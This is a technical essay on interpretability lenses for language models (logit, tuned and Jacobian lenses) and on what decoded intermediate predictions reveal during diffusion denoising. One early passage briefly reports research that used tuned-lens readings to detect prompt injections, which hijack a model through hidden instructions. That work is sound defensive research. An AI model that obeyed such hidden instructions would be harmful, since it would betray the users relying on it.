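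The other test, stimulus-response alignment, checks whether the lens output and the model's output change in the same direction, since both can change a lot but in different ways. For example, an edit to the vector that doubles the probability of "dog" in the lens output should have a similar effect on the model's output. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the vector's components along them with those from a different text. They then measured how well the two changes in log-probabilities agreed, giving rare tokens little weight. Agreement was better in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

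These results show that the tuned lens uses much the same directions as the model, but not that a particular word in the readout describes a step in the computation. The tests erase or replace whole directions, whereas people reading the lens usually draw conclusions from the top word.

### What the tuned lens leaves out

The readout also shows only part of the information in the vector. Belrose and colleagues saw this when trying to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to hijack a model. The tuned lens's readings across layers separated hijacked from normal inputs almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. On MC TACO, the readings scored only 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an existing method that used the full vector of one middle layer scored 1.00. The tuned lens did better than that method on ARC-Challenge, so a sequence of small readings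 sometimes contains information that is hard to find in one layer's vector.

In *What do your logits know?*, researchers at Apple measured the loss directly. They showed pictures of simple objects to three models that process both images and text, and asked questions such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to recover facts about the picture. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given the best layer's vector identified the object's colour 85 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent by chance. A probe given the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer identified it 62 percent of the time. The average error in counting the other objects rose from 0.60 to 1.13.

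Much of this loss came from looking at only two tokens. When the researchers included all the variants of "yes" and "no", such as "Yes" and "NO", the colour figure rose to 84 percent and the counting error fell to 0.74. Some of the loss came from the probe. In a test with ordinary photographs, a linear probe on the two-token readings correctly detected whether a person was present 75 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a more flexible probe and 94 percent when using the vector itself.

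So tuned lens scores can contain a good deal of information that a person reading them would miss. For example, nobody can tell the colour of a sphere from the scores for "yes" and "NO". The usual display, which shows only the top word at each layer, hides far more information than the projection removes.

### The cost of matching the output

The tuned lens also misses some information because of its training target. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. They read the layers at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". Their own lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the fragment the model was about to write.

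A tuned lens learns to predict "edly" from every layer, so its loss function counts a reading of "nine" in the middle of the network as an error, even if "nine" accurately describes the calculation under way. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, and they found it less useful for such work than the plain logit lens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the learned maps may obscure intermediate steps. The training that corrects the mismatch between layers thus makes the readout worse at showing how the model reaches its answer. The tuned lens is still the better choice for someone who only wants to know where the prediction is heading.

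The method of Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained map with a measured one. It starts from a question about cause and effect. If someone nudges the middle vector h_l slightly, how does the last layer's vector, h_final, change? The answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, with one entry for every pair of coordinates. The researchers compute it for a thousand prompts and average the results:

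J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

JacobianLens(h_l) = Norm(J_l h_l) W_U

Norm is the model's final normalisation. The average also covers effects on later positions in the text, so the lens can show words the model is inclined to use later. If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that a small change at layer l passes through the remaining layers unchanged, which is roughly true near the end of the network and much less true early on.

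Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words in their readout affect what the model does. In one example, they told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction and left the rest of the vector alone, the model answered "Rugby". In a larger set of such trials, the substituted word was among the model's top five answers 88 percent of the time.

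They also split the model's full representation of each concept into a part that the Jacobian lens can express and a remainder. The expressible part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. This small part therefore matters a great deal for what the model can put into words.

That leaves out content the model uses without putting it into words. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage about past events to continue, it used the correct tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens while the model processed the passage. "Past" did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

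The Jacobian lens has further limits. It can identify only concepts that fit into one token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. At some positions, its top words make no sense to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack this kind of content or hold it in a form the lens can't read. "Garland" raised much the same question in 2020.

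Other successors describe a vector in sentences instead of single words. Barez and colleagues discuss Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a second prompt and lets the model continue from there. The prompt might be a list of repetitions such as "cat → cat; hello → hello", with the unknown vector in the next slot. The model was never trained on such transplants, so the vector's content can get distorted. LatentQA addresses this by training a model to answer questions about vectors. But that model may infer the original prompt and answer from it, in which case a fluent explanation may contain nothing that an observer couldn't have guessed from the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this shortcut to be severe and widespread.

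### Readable and used

Better decoding doesn't by itself show that the model uses the decoded information. For example, when a model translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens shows English words in the middle layers, and many people have taken this to mean that the model translates by way of English. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a university course page, uses this case to teach caution. The unembedding matrix was trained mostly on English text and may turn almost any vector into English words, and the way the tokenizer splits up other languages could have a similar effect. Even if the vectors represent English words, the later layers may not use them.

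The suspicion that the unembedding favors English is reasonable, given the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in GPT-Neo. One could test it by running the lens on vectors unrelated to translation and counting how often English words appear. However, finding out whether the English words affect the Chinese output requires changing them and observing the result.

*PatchLens* describes a small intervention on a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researchers took the layer-20 vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer. The model then answered "Paris", even though the logit lens ranked "France" first for that vector and "Paris" third.

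Such a transplant moves the whole vector, so it can't show which of the vector's readable contents caused the effect. The Soccer and Rugby swap is more precise because it changes only two directions. Gurnee and colleagues also mention Li and others, who used the plain logit lens to read the intermediate step of a two-step question, then redirected the answer by editing along the directions they had read. Logit lens readings can therefore reflect something the model uses, but each case needs its own test. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one because, as Barez and colleagues point out, erasing a piece of information may leave the output unchanged if the network also holds it elsewhere.

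### Five distortions

These findings come down to five ways in which a readout of a half-finished computation can mislead, and the later sections test each of them on denoising:

1. Basis mismatch. The intermediate state encodes its content along other directions than the decoder expects. In language models, a learned affine map for each layer corrects much of this.
2. Systematic bias. Averaged over many inputs, the readout favours some outputs more than the finished computation does, so anyone who knows the bias can predict which way later readings will move. The tuned lens greatly reduces this.
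3. Misleading early readouts. An early reading looks like a first guess at the answer but is an artefact of the decoder or an echo of the input. Tuning makes early readings more accurate as forecasts, but they may then show the answer in place of the step that the model is working on.
4. Omission of content that is present. The state contains information that the readout doesn't display, either because the projection loses it or because people look at only the top few words. Every lens described here has this problem.
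5. Readability without causal role. The readout shows something recognisable that the rest of the computation may not use. Only an intervention on the state can tell.

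## Does the change of basis between layers have a counterpart between denoising steps?

The change of basis between a language model's layers has no counterpart between denoising steps. It arises in language models because nothing fixes the directions in which a middle layer stores its content. In diffusion, the forward process mixes noise into the clean image or latent using a formula that keeps every noisy state in the same coordinates. Latent diffusion has a different mismatch, because its image decoder receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Within a single run of the denoising network, the same basis mismatch can occur between layers as in a language model.

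### Pixels keep their places

In a pixel-space model, each coordinate of the noisy state represents the same pixel and colour channel at every step. The formula x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε multiplies every coordinate of the clean image x_0 by the same α_t, then adds noise. The average of all noisy versions of an image is therefore the image times α_t, as *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) notes. Dividing x_t by α_t gives the clean image plus noise. A rotation would mix the pixels, and undoing it would require knowing the rotation.

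Belrose and colleagues looked for drift between layers by comparing covariance matrices. For noisy states, one can write the covariance down. If C is the covariance of clean images and I is the identity matrix, then

Cov(x_t) = α_t² C + σ_t² I

Rescaling C and adding a multiple of I does not change its eigenvectors, which are the main directions of variation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, the correlation falls to 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.32, but the pixels still mostly brighten and darken together. The cosine similarity between the clean and noisy covariances is 0.91, even though their eigenvectors are the same. A drop in cosine similarity therefore shows that the statistics have changed, but not necessarily that the basis has.

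Training keeps the sampler to this format. If a denoiser rotated its output, the training loss would penalise it, and the next step would receive an array unlike anything in its training data. The scale and the noise do change from step to step. The scale is easy to undo, but no fixed map can remove the noise because it differs in every run.

### What an image decoder makes of noise

An image decoder is a trained network, and its training covers only a small part of all possible latents, whereas a screen accepts any array of pixel values. The axes of a noisy latent have the same meaning as those of a clean one, but the values along them come from a different distribution.

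Decoders differ in how much noise their training latents contained. Most latent diffusion models use a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent. The decoder trains on random draws around that mean. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* that this makes VAE decoders tolerant of a little noise. Their representation autoencoder uses a frozen image-recognition network as its encoder and has no random draw, so its decoder trains only on clean latents unless the researchers add noise.

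In *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), Liu, Qin and colleagues measured how noise affects such a decoder's reconstructions. They encoded photographs, added noise to the latents, decoded them and compared the results with the originals. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared pixel error.

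| Decoder | Clean latent | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean latents | 32.32 | 17.72 | 13.68 |
| Retrained with noise of 0.1 | 25.45 | 23.56 | 19.98 |
| Retrained with noise between 0 and 0.2 | 30.91 | 23.78 | 21.61 |

Noise of 0.1 multiplies the squared error of the decoder trained on clean latents by about 29. The typical pixel error rises from roughly 6 to roughly 33 grey levels out of 255.

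Liu and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the shape of the data. Real latents lie on or near a thin surface in latent space, called the data manifold. Training does not constrain how the decoder responds to directions that lead off this surface, and noise points mostly in those directions. In a toy experiment, they place two-dimensional data in spaces of up to 128 dimensions. At 128 dimensions, evenly spread noise has 98 percent of its variance off the data plane. They train a small diffusion model on this data and decode its samples with a formula that recovers the two real dimensions correctly but can also respond to the others. The samples keep their shape at any dimension if that extra response is switched off. As the response is turned up in the 128-dimensional space, small errors along the many extra directions add up until the shape is lost.

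Their real latents have 768 numbers for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, as many as the patch has colour values. If this explanation is right, a more compact latent should be affected less. *RAC* (2026) reports results for TAESD, a small decoder for the compact latents of Stable Diffusion, an earlier relative of SDXL. On 1,000 images, its PSNR was 24.16 with clean latents and 23.68 with noise at a tenth of the latent's standard deviation. With noise at half the standard deviation, PSNR fell to 17.81, which corresponds to about four times the squared error on clean latents. These results fit the explanation, although the two studies used different decoders, images and noise scales.

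Noise of half a standard deviation is small compared with the noise during most of a sampling run. If the latents have a standard deviation of 1 and the viewer has divided the noisy latent by α, the relative noise is σ/α. In the schedule of Zheng and colleagues, where the weight of the noise falls evenly from 1 to 0, this ratio falls to 0.5 only after two-thirds of the schedule. The early steps are therefore far outside the range that either study tested. Decoding a noisy latent from those steps probably shows more about how the decoder responds to noise than about the final image.

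Training a decoder on noisy latents can make it more tolerant of noise, as the last two rows of the table show, but its clean reconstructions get worse. Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off: adding noise to the decoder's training improved the FID of generated images from 4.81 to 4.28 but worsened that of reconstructions from 0.49 to 0.57. *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers* (2025) uses heavy corruption as its main training method. The decoder has to restore pictures from latents mixed with noise, with some image patches hidden as well. *RAC* instead changes the decoder's design so that it works in four small steps. It scored 19.14 at the strongest noise, compared with 17.81 for TAESD. A claim about what a noisy latent contains should therefore name the decoder, since another decoder could produce a noticeably different picture.

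Text latents seem to hold up well under moderate noise. In *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), a text autoencoder reconstructed its input with an accuracy of about 0.92 at noise level 250, and accuracy fell more noticeably at higher noise levels. One likely reason is that a text decoder chooses each token from a fixed list, so a small shift in the latent often leaves the choice unchanged. An image decoder doesn't choose from a list, so every shift changes some pixel values.

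### Previews without a decoder

Image-generation programs such as ComfyUI offer a preview that takes less computation because it skips the image decoder. The preview multiplies the numbers in each latent cell by a small fixed matrix to get one colour. With four numbers per cell, the matrix has twelve entries. An image of 512 by 512 pixels appears as a thumbnail of 64 by 64.

Because this map is linear, its errors are easy to predict. Noise in the latent appears as coloured specks of proportional strength, which the map can't turn into textures as a trained network might. But the preview can't show anything smaller than a cell, and its colours are wrong wherever the decoder's response is far from linear. It could still be used to check the decoder. If a large shape appears in the decoded picture of a noisy latent but not in the preview, the decoder may have added it.

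Another useful property of a linear preview is that the preview of an average latent is the average of the individual previews. The image decoder lacks this property, which causes trouble even when the latent contains no visible noise.

### Decoding an average

In latent diffusion, people usually decode the predicted clean latent instead of the noisy one. This prediction is approximately the average of all the clean latents that could have led to the current noisy state, for reasons that the next section explains. Write D for the decoder and E[z0 | z_t] for that average. If D is nonlinear, then in general

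D(E[z0 | z_t]) ≠ E[D(z0) | z_t]

The left side is the picture that the readout shows. The right side is the average of the pictures that the model might produce.

Suppose a latent is a single number z, the decoder is D(z) = z², and z0 is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The average latent is 0, which decodes to 0. But both possible latents decode to 1, so the average of the decoded images is 1. If −1 is black and 1 is white, the readout shows a mid-grey pixel even though the finished pixel is certain to be white.

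The error shrinks as the sampler settles on one of the two latents. If z0 = 1 has probability 90 percent, the average latent is 0.8 and decodes to 0.64. At 99 percent, the average is 0.98 and decodes to 0.96. The gaps of 1, 0.36 and 0.04 equal the variances of z0 in the three cases. For other smooth decoders, the gap is roughly half the decoder's curvature (its second derivative) times the variance when the variance is small.

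This gap, which statisticians call a Jensen gap, therefore disappears if the decoder is linear or if only one clean latent remains possible. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) gives the same two conditions. *A Score-based Generative Solver for PDE-constrained Inverse Problems with Complex Priors* (2024) notes that a closely related gap tends to zero as denoising nears its end. Errors should be largest at early steps, when many different latents are still possible.

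The variance can in principle be computed from the denoiser. *Latent Refinement via Flow Matching for Training-free Linear Inverse Problem Solving* (2025) derives the formula

Cov[z0 | z_t] = (σ_t² / α_t) × ∂E[z0 | z_t] / ∂z_t

The last factor measures how much the predicted clean latent changes when the noisy one changes slightly. If it changes a lot, the prediction is an average over very different latents, and its decoded picture is less reliable. In the squaring example, this formula gives the same variances of 1, 0.36 and 0.04.

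The example is unrealistic in that the squaring rule sets an output for every latent. A real decoder learns from latents like −1 and 1, and its training may do little to determine its output for 0. A decoder that always outputs 1 would fit those two latents perfectly and have no gap. The size of the gap in a real system depends on how the decoder behaves between its training examples, so we can't determine it from theory alone.

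Pixel-space models avoid this error because they have no image decoder. Their predicted clean image may be blurred, but it approximates the average of the possible images.

### Evidence from image restoration

*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* finds a large gap of this kind in particle physics. The task is to reconstruct the energy and momentum of top quarks and then calculate quantities such as squared masses from them. Calculating the quantity for many possible reconstructions and averaging the results gave substantially lower errors than calculating it once from the averaged reconstruction. According to the paper, the gap persists even when the possibilities cluster around one value, if they are spread out enough. The result shows that the gap can matter in practice, but it can't be used to estimate the gap's size in image decoders because the formulas in the paper are strongly nonlinear and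 the uncertainties are wide.

For images, the evidence comes from inverse problems, which involve recovering a clean picture from a blurred or incomplete measurement. A standard method, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), compares the predicted clean image with the measurement at every step and adjusts the noisy state to reduce the difference. The obvious extension to latent models compares the decoded prediction, D(E[z0 | z_t]), with the measurement. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Provably via Posterior Sampling with Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) reports trying this extension and finding that it does not work.

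*Solving Inverse Problems with Latent Diffusion Models via Hard Data Consistency* (2023) suggests the decoder's nonlinearity as one possible reason and shows an example in which the average of two latents decodes to a blurry, unrealistic image. *Align & Invert* (2025) also attributes the artefacts of latent DPS largely to nonlinearity.

Two other explanations fit the failure equally well. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) attributes the failure to decoding and encoding not being one-to-one. Many latents can decode to pictures that match the measurement, so the nudge may pull towards any of them while the diffusion model pulls towards a particular one.

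Wu, Xie and Lv (2026), in *Hybrid-Domain Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems via Latent Flow Matching*, point to the compression. A typical latent has only 2.1 percent as many numbers as the image has colour values, so small changes to the latent can move the image in only a small fraction of the possible directions. Any correction perpendicular to those directions has no effect on the latent. During inpainting, in which the model fills in missing pixels, they found that the latent corrections shrank by about five orders of magnitude while the pixel corrections stayed steady.

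Either problem would make the nudging fail even if the decoded prediction were a perfect average picture. The failure of latent DPS is therefore weak evidence of how much that picture misleads someone who only looks at it. The example of the two averaged latents is more relevant, but it is only one example, and averaging two arbitrary latents is a harsher test than averaging latents compatible with the same noisy state.

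Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that decoded predictions can be good enough to use as a starting point for corrections. Their method decodes the predicted clean latent at each step, corrects the picture in pixel space, and then searches for a latent that decodes to the corrected picture. They call the decoded prediction the model's best estimate of the clean image, but under squared error this is true only if the gap is negligible. The method still beat its competitors on most tasks. On faces with randomly missing pixels, it reached a PSNR of 34.62, compared with 32.74 for the next best method. However, the pixel corrections may repair some of the decoder's errors. The sampler also starts from a mixture of noise and an encoded version of the measurement, so it may never pass through the early states where the gap should be largest.

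A direct measurement would complete the run many times from the same noisy latent, with fresh noise each time, then decode each finished latent and compare the average of the pictures with the decoded prediction. Repeating this at several noise levels would show from which step onwards the decoded prediction closely matches the average picture.

### Inside the denoising network

The forward process does not constrain the hidden vectors within a denoising step, so each layer can encode information in any form that later layers can use. Applying the output head to an early layer therefore creates the same conditions that cause problems for the logit lens.

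In *Steering Without Breaking*, the raw lens, which ignores the noise level, matched MDLM's finished text at no more than about 8 percent of positions. The conditioned lens, which uses the full output head, reached 87 percent. On SEDD, the figures were 72 and 86 percent. The paper concludes that the noise level fundamentally transforms the hidden representation, but the raw lens also omits the final normalisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise level. It doesn't isolate basis mismatch between layers either, because MDLM's maximum of 8 percent includes the last layer, which the output head was trained to read. The conditioned lens provides better evidence about depth. At MDLM's final denoising step, its agreement with the finished text was 21 percent after the first layer, 55 percent after the sixth and 87 percent after the last. This rise may reflect progress in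 the computation, a better match with the output head, or both. In the larger models DREAM and LLaDA, which don't adjust for the noise level, the raw lens reached 93 and 100 percent, but agreement jumped at a late layer.

In image denoisers, the noisy state can reach the picture through the output head, as well as through the scaled copy that some models add to their output. In Zheng and colleagues' model, the main stack of layers passes its result to a wide two-layer head that also takes in the noisy latent. If this head received a meaningless vector from an early layer, it might still remove some of the noise and produce a plausible picture. A fair test of the early layer would compare the picture decoded from its vector with the head's output when the vector is blank or comes from a different image.

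### Is it enough to reuse the same weights?

A denoiser uses the same weights at every step, which might keep the readout stable between steps. The language model Huginn can be used to test this idea because it also reuses its weights. It further resembles a diffusion model in that its loop starts from a random vector and takes in the encoded prompt again on every pass.

Each pass goes through four blocks, R1 to R4, and the coda follows the last pass. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* ran 16 passes on 100 arithmetic questions, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. The paper decoded the vector after every block with both the plain logit lens and the coda lens.

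The readings swung back and forth within every pass, whereas they should have improved smoothly from block to block if shared weights were enough. With the logit lens, many of the top tokens after R1, R2 and R3 were numbers or minus signs, as one would expect during arithmetic, but almost none were after R4. With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens after R4 were numeric, but almost none were after R1 and R2.

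For one vector after R4, the logit lens gave "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2". For a vector after R1, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone who used only one lens would conclude that numbers had appeared in the model's intermediate states and disappeared again 16 times.

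*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* suggests that R4 differs because its output has to serve both the next pass and the coda. That would also explain why the coda lens can read R4's output, since the coda normally receives it. The model works with different numbers of passes (the paper tests 4 to 256), so the coda has to be able to use R4's output after any of them.

The readings were much steadier when the paper compared the same block across passes. It used R3 with the logit lens and R4 with the coda lens, on 67 questions that the model had answered correctly. Under both lenses, the correct answer rose quickly towards the top of the list over the early passes. The samples are small and come from one model that answers only 19 percent of such questions correctly, but the swings between blocks recur on every pass, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

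In Huginn, shared weights don't keep a readout stable within a pass. A readout works better when it takes the state at the same point of every pass and uses a decoder that normally receives the state there. The predicted clean image meets both conditions, because each noisy state enters the denoiser at the same point and the denoiser was trained on every noise level. The forward process also fixes what each coordinate of the noisy state means, and Huginn has no equivalent. A readout of a denoiser's hidden layers has neither advantage. Comparing the same layer across steps would at least avoid swings like Huginn's, although the noise level could still change how that layer encodes its content.

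## Is a blurred early prediction a wrong guess or a correct average?

A blurred early prediction is a correct average, or close to one. Training with squared error teaches the network to predict the posterior mean, which is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the current noisy state, weighted by their probability. This average doesn't have to resemble any finished image, and it can differ a lot from the image that the run will produce. For an ideal network without guidance, the predictions also have the right average over many runs, unlike those of the logit lens. Guidance and training errors both introduce bias.

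### Why squared error leads to an average

The network receives a noisy state x_t and has to return one array g, although many clean images x_0 may fit. Its expected squared error at each pixel is

E[(x_0 − g)² | x_t] = Var(x_0 | x_t) + (E[x_0 | x_t] − g)²

E[· | x_t] is the average over all clean images that fit x_t, and Var is their variance. The choice of g does not affect the variance. The other term is zero only if g equals the posterior mean, as *Zero-Shot Solving of Imaging Inverse Problems via Noise-Refined Likelihood Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) proves with the same decomposition. A network that predicts noise has the same optimum, because the error in ε̂ is the error in x̂0 multiplied by −α/σ.

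Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean without listing the clean images:

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / α_t

Here p_t is the probability density of noisy states at level t. The gradient of its logarithm, called the score, points towards more common noisy states. Lai and colleagues describe the result as "the average over all plausible clean signals".

The blog post *The paradox of diffusion distillation* attributes the blur to this average. The prediction lies at the centre of a region of likely images, and that centre need not be a typical image. Noise hides fine detail, so the images in the region differ in their detail, and averaging them removes it. Each sampling step resolves some of the uncertainty, which shrinks the region and sharpens the prediction.

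### One pixel, three answers

Suppose an image has only one pixel, which is black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability. To keep the formulas short, we add noise without shrinking the pixel's value, so α = 1 and x_t = x_0 + σε. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) uses the same two data points.

The noise follows a bell curve, so a state x is e^(2x/σ²) times as likely to come from a white pixel as from a black one. The posterior mean is the probability of white minus the probability of black, which works out to

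x̂0 = tanh(x_t / σ²)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that passes through zero. At σ = 2 and x_t = 1, white has a probability of 62 percent and black 38 percent, so x̂0 = 0.245. On the usual 0–255 scale that is a grey of 159, which no finished image contains. This grey still gives the lowest expected squared error, 0.94. Answering "white" would be right 62 percent of the time, but its expected squared error is 1.51.

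A deterministic sampler that starts from this state always ends at white. With α = 1 and r for σ_next/σ, the deterministic rule becomes

x_next = r x_t + (1 − r) x̂0

Because tanh has the same sign as its input, both terms are positive whenever x_t is positive, and no step can take a positive state to zero or below. The table shows the run with σ halved at each step.

| σ | Noisy state | Predicted clean pixel | Probability of white | Endpoint of this run |
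|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.245 | 62% | white |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.553 | 78% | white |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.982 | 99% | white |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.000 | nearly 100% | white |

The last three columns show different quantities for the same state. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is 0.245, the clean pixel has a 62 percent chance of being white given this state, and the deterministic run from this state always ends at white. With a sampler that adds the right amount of fresh noise, 38 percent of the continuations from this state end at black.

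For this one pixel, a viewer can recover the probabilities from the average of 0.245, but only if the viewer knows the two values it can take. With two pixels, even that knowledge isn't enough. If the pixels are either both black or both white, with equal probability, each pixel's average is grey. The averages are the same if one pixel is black and the other white, with both arrangements equally likely. A probability for each possible picture, like the probability a language model gives each token, would distinguish the two cases.

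### Testing for the logit lens's bias

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average output of the logit lens differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The ideal x̂0 passes the equivalent test at every noise level, because

E[x̂0(x_t)] = E[ E[x_0 | x_t] ] = E[x_0]

The second equality is the tower property: averaging the averages of groups, weighted by group size, gives the overall average. Averaging the ideal predictions over all noisy states at a given noise level therefore gives the average clean image. The individual predictions are blurrier than finished images and differ less from one another, but they are not systematically biased.

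A viewer can bring the bias back by rounding. Suppose that 90 percent of the clean pixels are white, with a value of 1, and the rest are black, with a value of −1. Near pure noise, every prediction is close to the correct average, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a viewer who rounds would call every pixel white, although one in ten turns out black. In the same way, early predictions of faces can all show the most common version of a feature that varies in the finished images.

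There is also a stronger property, which concerns a single run. Let x_s be a later, less noisy state. Under the exact stochastic reverse process,

E[x̂0(x_s) | x_t] = x̂0(x_t)

The sequence of predictions is a martingale, which means that the best forecast of the next prediction is the current one. In the forward process, x_t is x_s with more noise added, so once x_s is known, x_t adds no information about x_0. Therefore x̂0(x_s) = E[x_0 | x_s] = E[x_0 | x_s, x_t]. Averaging this over all the states x_s that could follow x_t gives E[x_0 | x_t], again by the tower property, and this is x̂0(x_t).

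*Consistent Diffusion Models* (Daras, Dimakis and colleagues, 2023) proves that a denoiser has this property exactly when each of its predictions equals the average image that the stochastic sampler would go on to generate. In the pixel example, a run with fresh noise might move from 1.00 at σ = 2 to 1.5 at σ = 1, where the prediction is 0.91, or to −0.5, where the prediction is −0.46. Averaged over all possible moves, the prediction stays at 0.245. The gambler who could profit from the logit lens would make nothing on average here, because a ticket that costs x̂0 and pays the value of the finished pixel is fairly priced at every step.

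### Predictable changes without fresh noise

If the sampler is deterministic, an early prediction no longer equals the average final output from that state. In the table, the prediction rises from 0.245 to 1, and every run from the same state does the same. The rule for the next state implies that x_next is at least r x_t when x_t is positive. Dividing by σ_next² = r²σ² shows that the input to tanh grows by a factor of at least 1/r per step, so positive predictions always rise and negative ones always fall.

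Over all starting points, the rises and falls cancel, so the average prediction stays at zero. The deterministic sampler thus passes the test that the logit lens failed, but its predictions are not a martingale. This can happen because, as Daras and colleagues remark, different processes can have the same distribution of noisy states at every level but link one level to the next differently.

Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, solve the deterministic sampler exactly for data that follow a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in many dimensions. They write separate formulas for the prediction and the endpoint along each main direction in which the data vary. Dividing one formula by the other gives the prediction's distance from the data average as a fraction of the endpoint's distance:

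√( α²λ / (α²λ + σ²) )

Here λ is the variance of the data along that direction. The fraction stays below 1 and approaches 1 as the noise disappears. It is 0.71 when σ = α√λ. On such data, each early prediction is a muted version of the final image, and anyone who knows λ can compute how muted it is.

Wang and Vastola call x̂0 the "endpoint estimate" and note that it is the best estimate of x_0 by squared error. That is true when x_0 is a clean image drawn at random from those that fit the state, but x̂0 is not the best estimate of where a deterministic run will end. For the pixel, the sign of x_t would be a perfect estimate of that endpoint.

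### What guidance does to the average

The formula for x̂0 is linear in ε̂, so mixing two noise estimates amounts to mixing two predicted images. With w for the guidance strength, the guided prediction is

x̂0(guided) = x̂0(no prompt) + w (x̂0(prompt) − x̂0(no prompt))

At a guidance strength of w = 1, the guided prediction is the average of the clean images that fit both the noisy state and the prompt. Above 1, the prediction moves past that average and may fall outside the range of possible images. If the prompt asks for a white pixel, for example, the network with the prompt predicts 1 from any state. At σ = 2 and x_t = 1, the prediction without the prompt is 0.245, so a guidance strength of 3 gives 0.245 + 3 × 0.755 = 2.51, far above the value of 1 for white. If σ is halved at each step as before, the guided predictions fall towards the endpoint (2.51, 1.12, 1.00), whereas the unguided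 ones rose.

Real systems overshoot as well. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's image generator Imagen, reports that high guidance pushed x̂0 outside the training images' range of −1 to 1. Clipping the values to that range at every step was essential to avoid blank images, but the results were still too saturated and lacked detail. A second method, which also moves pixels near the two limits inwards, gave more realistic pictures. Anyone viewing x̂0 in such a system therefore needs to know whether the picture shows the prediction before or after this treatment.

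Guidance can also shift the finished images. Xia, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Rectified Diffusion Guidance for Conditional Generation*, prove this for a one-dimensional example in which the prompt is a number c and the correct outputs follow a normal distribution with mean c and variance 1. At a guidance strength of 3, the deterministic sampler's outputs have mean 2c and variance 1/4. At higher strengths, the mean is at least 2c.

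We can test the readout with the same example. Near pure noise, the prompted prediction is close to c and the unprompted one is close to 0, so at strength 3 the guided prediction is close to 3c. It then has to fall to 2c on average by the end of the run. The early pictures therefore overshoot even the shifted outputs, and anyone who knows the guidance strength can predict the correction. The logit lens has the same kind of bias, although the two can't be expressed in the same units.

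The tower property doesn't apply to guided predictions because it requires the network to return the posterior mean of a forward process. Xia and colleagues prove that guided denoising does not reverse the original noising process. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, add that guidance works differently with the sampler of Ho and colleagues than with the deterministic one, and that it doesn't produce the sharpened distribution commonly attributed to it with either. It is therefore unclear which set of images a guided x̂0 should be the average of. Xia and colleagues propose a correction that weights the prompted and unprompted estimates separately, using a precomputed table of weights chosen so that the average no longer shifts.

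Guidance can also make early predictions look more certain. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) trains models on one-dimensional data in two narrow clusters, at −1 and 1, and guides them with a separate classifier. Stronger guidance bends the sampling paths away from the area around zero, where the classifier is uncertain. If image models behave the same way, some of the sharpness of an early prediction may come from guidance rather than from what the noisy state already determines.

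### Errors in trained networks

A real network only approximates the posterior mean. *On Calibrating Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to detect part of the error. An ideal network's predicted noise averages to zero over all noisy states at any one noise level. For trained networks, this average was nonzero on all five image datasets tested. Its size grew with the noise level on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), AFHQv2 (animal faces) and FFHQ (human faces), but shrank on CelebA (celebrity faces).

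The formula for x̂0 turns this into an error in the average picture:

E[x̂0] − E[x_0] = −(σ/α) E[ε̂]

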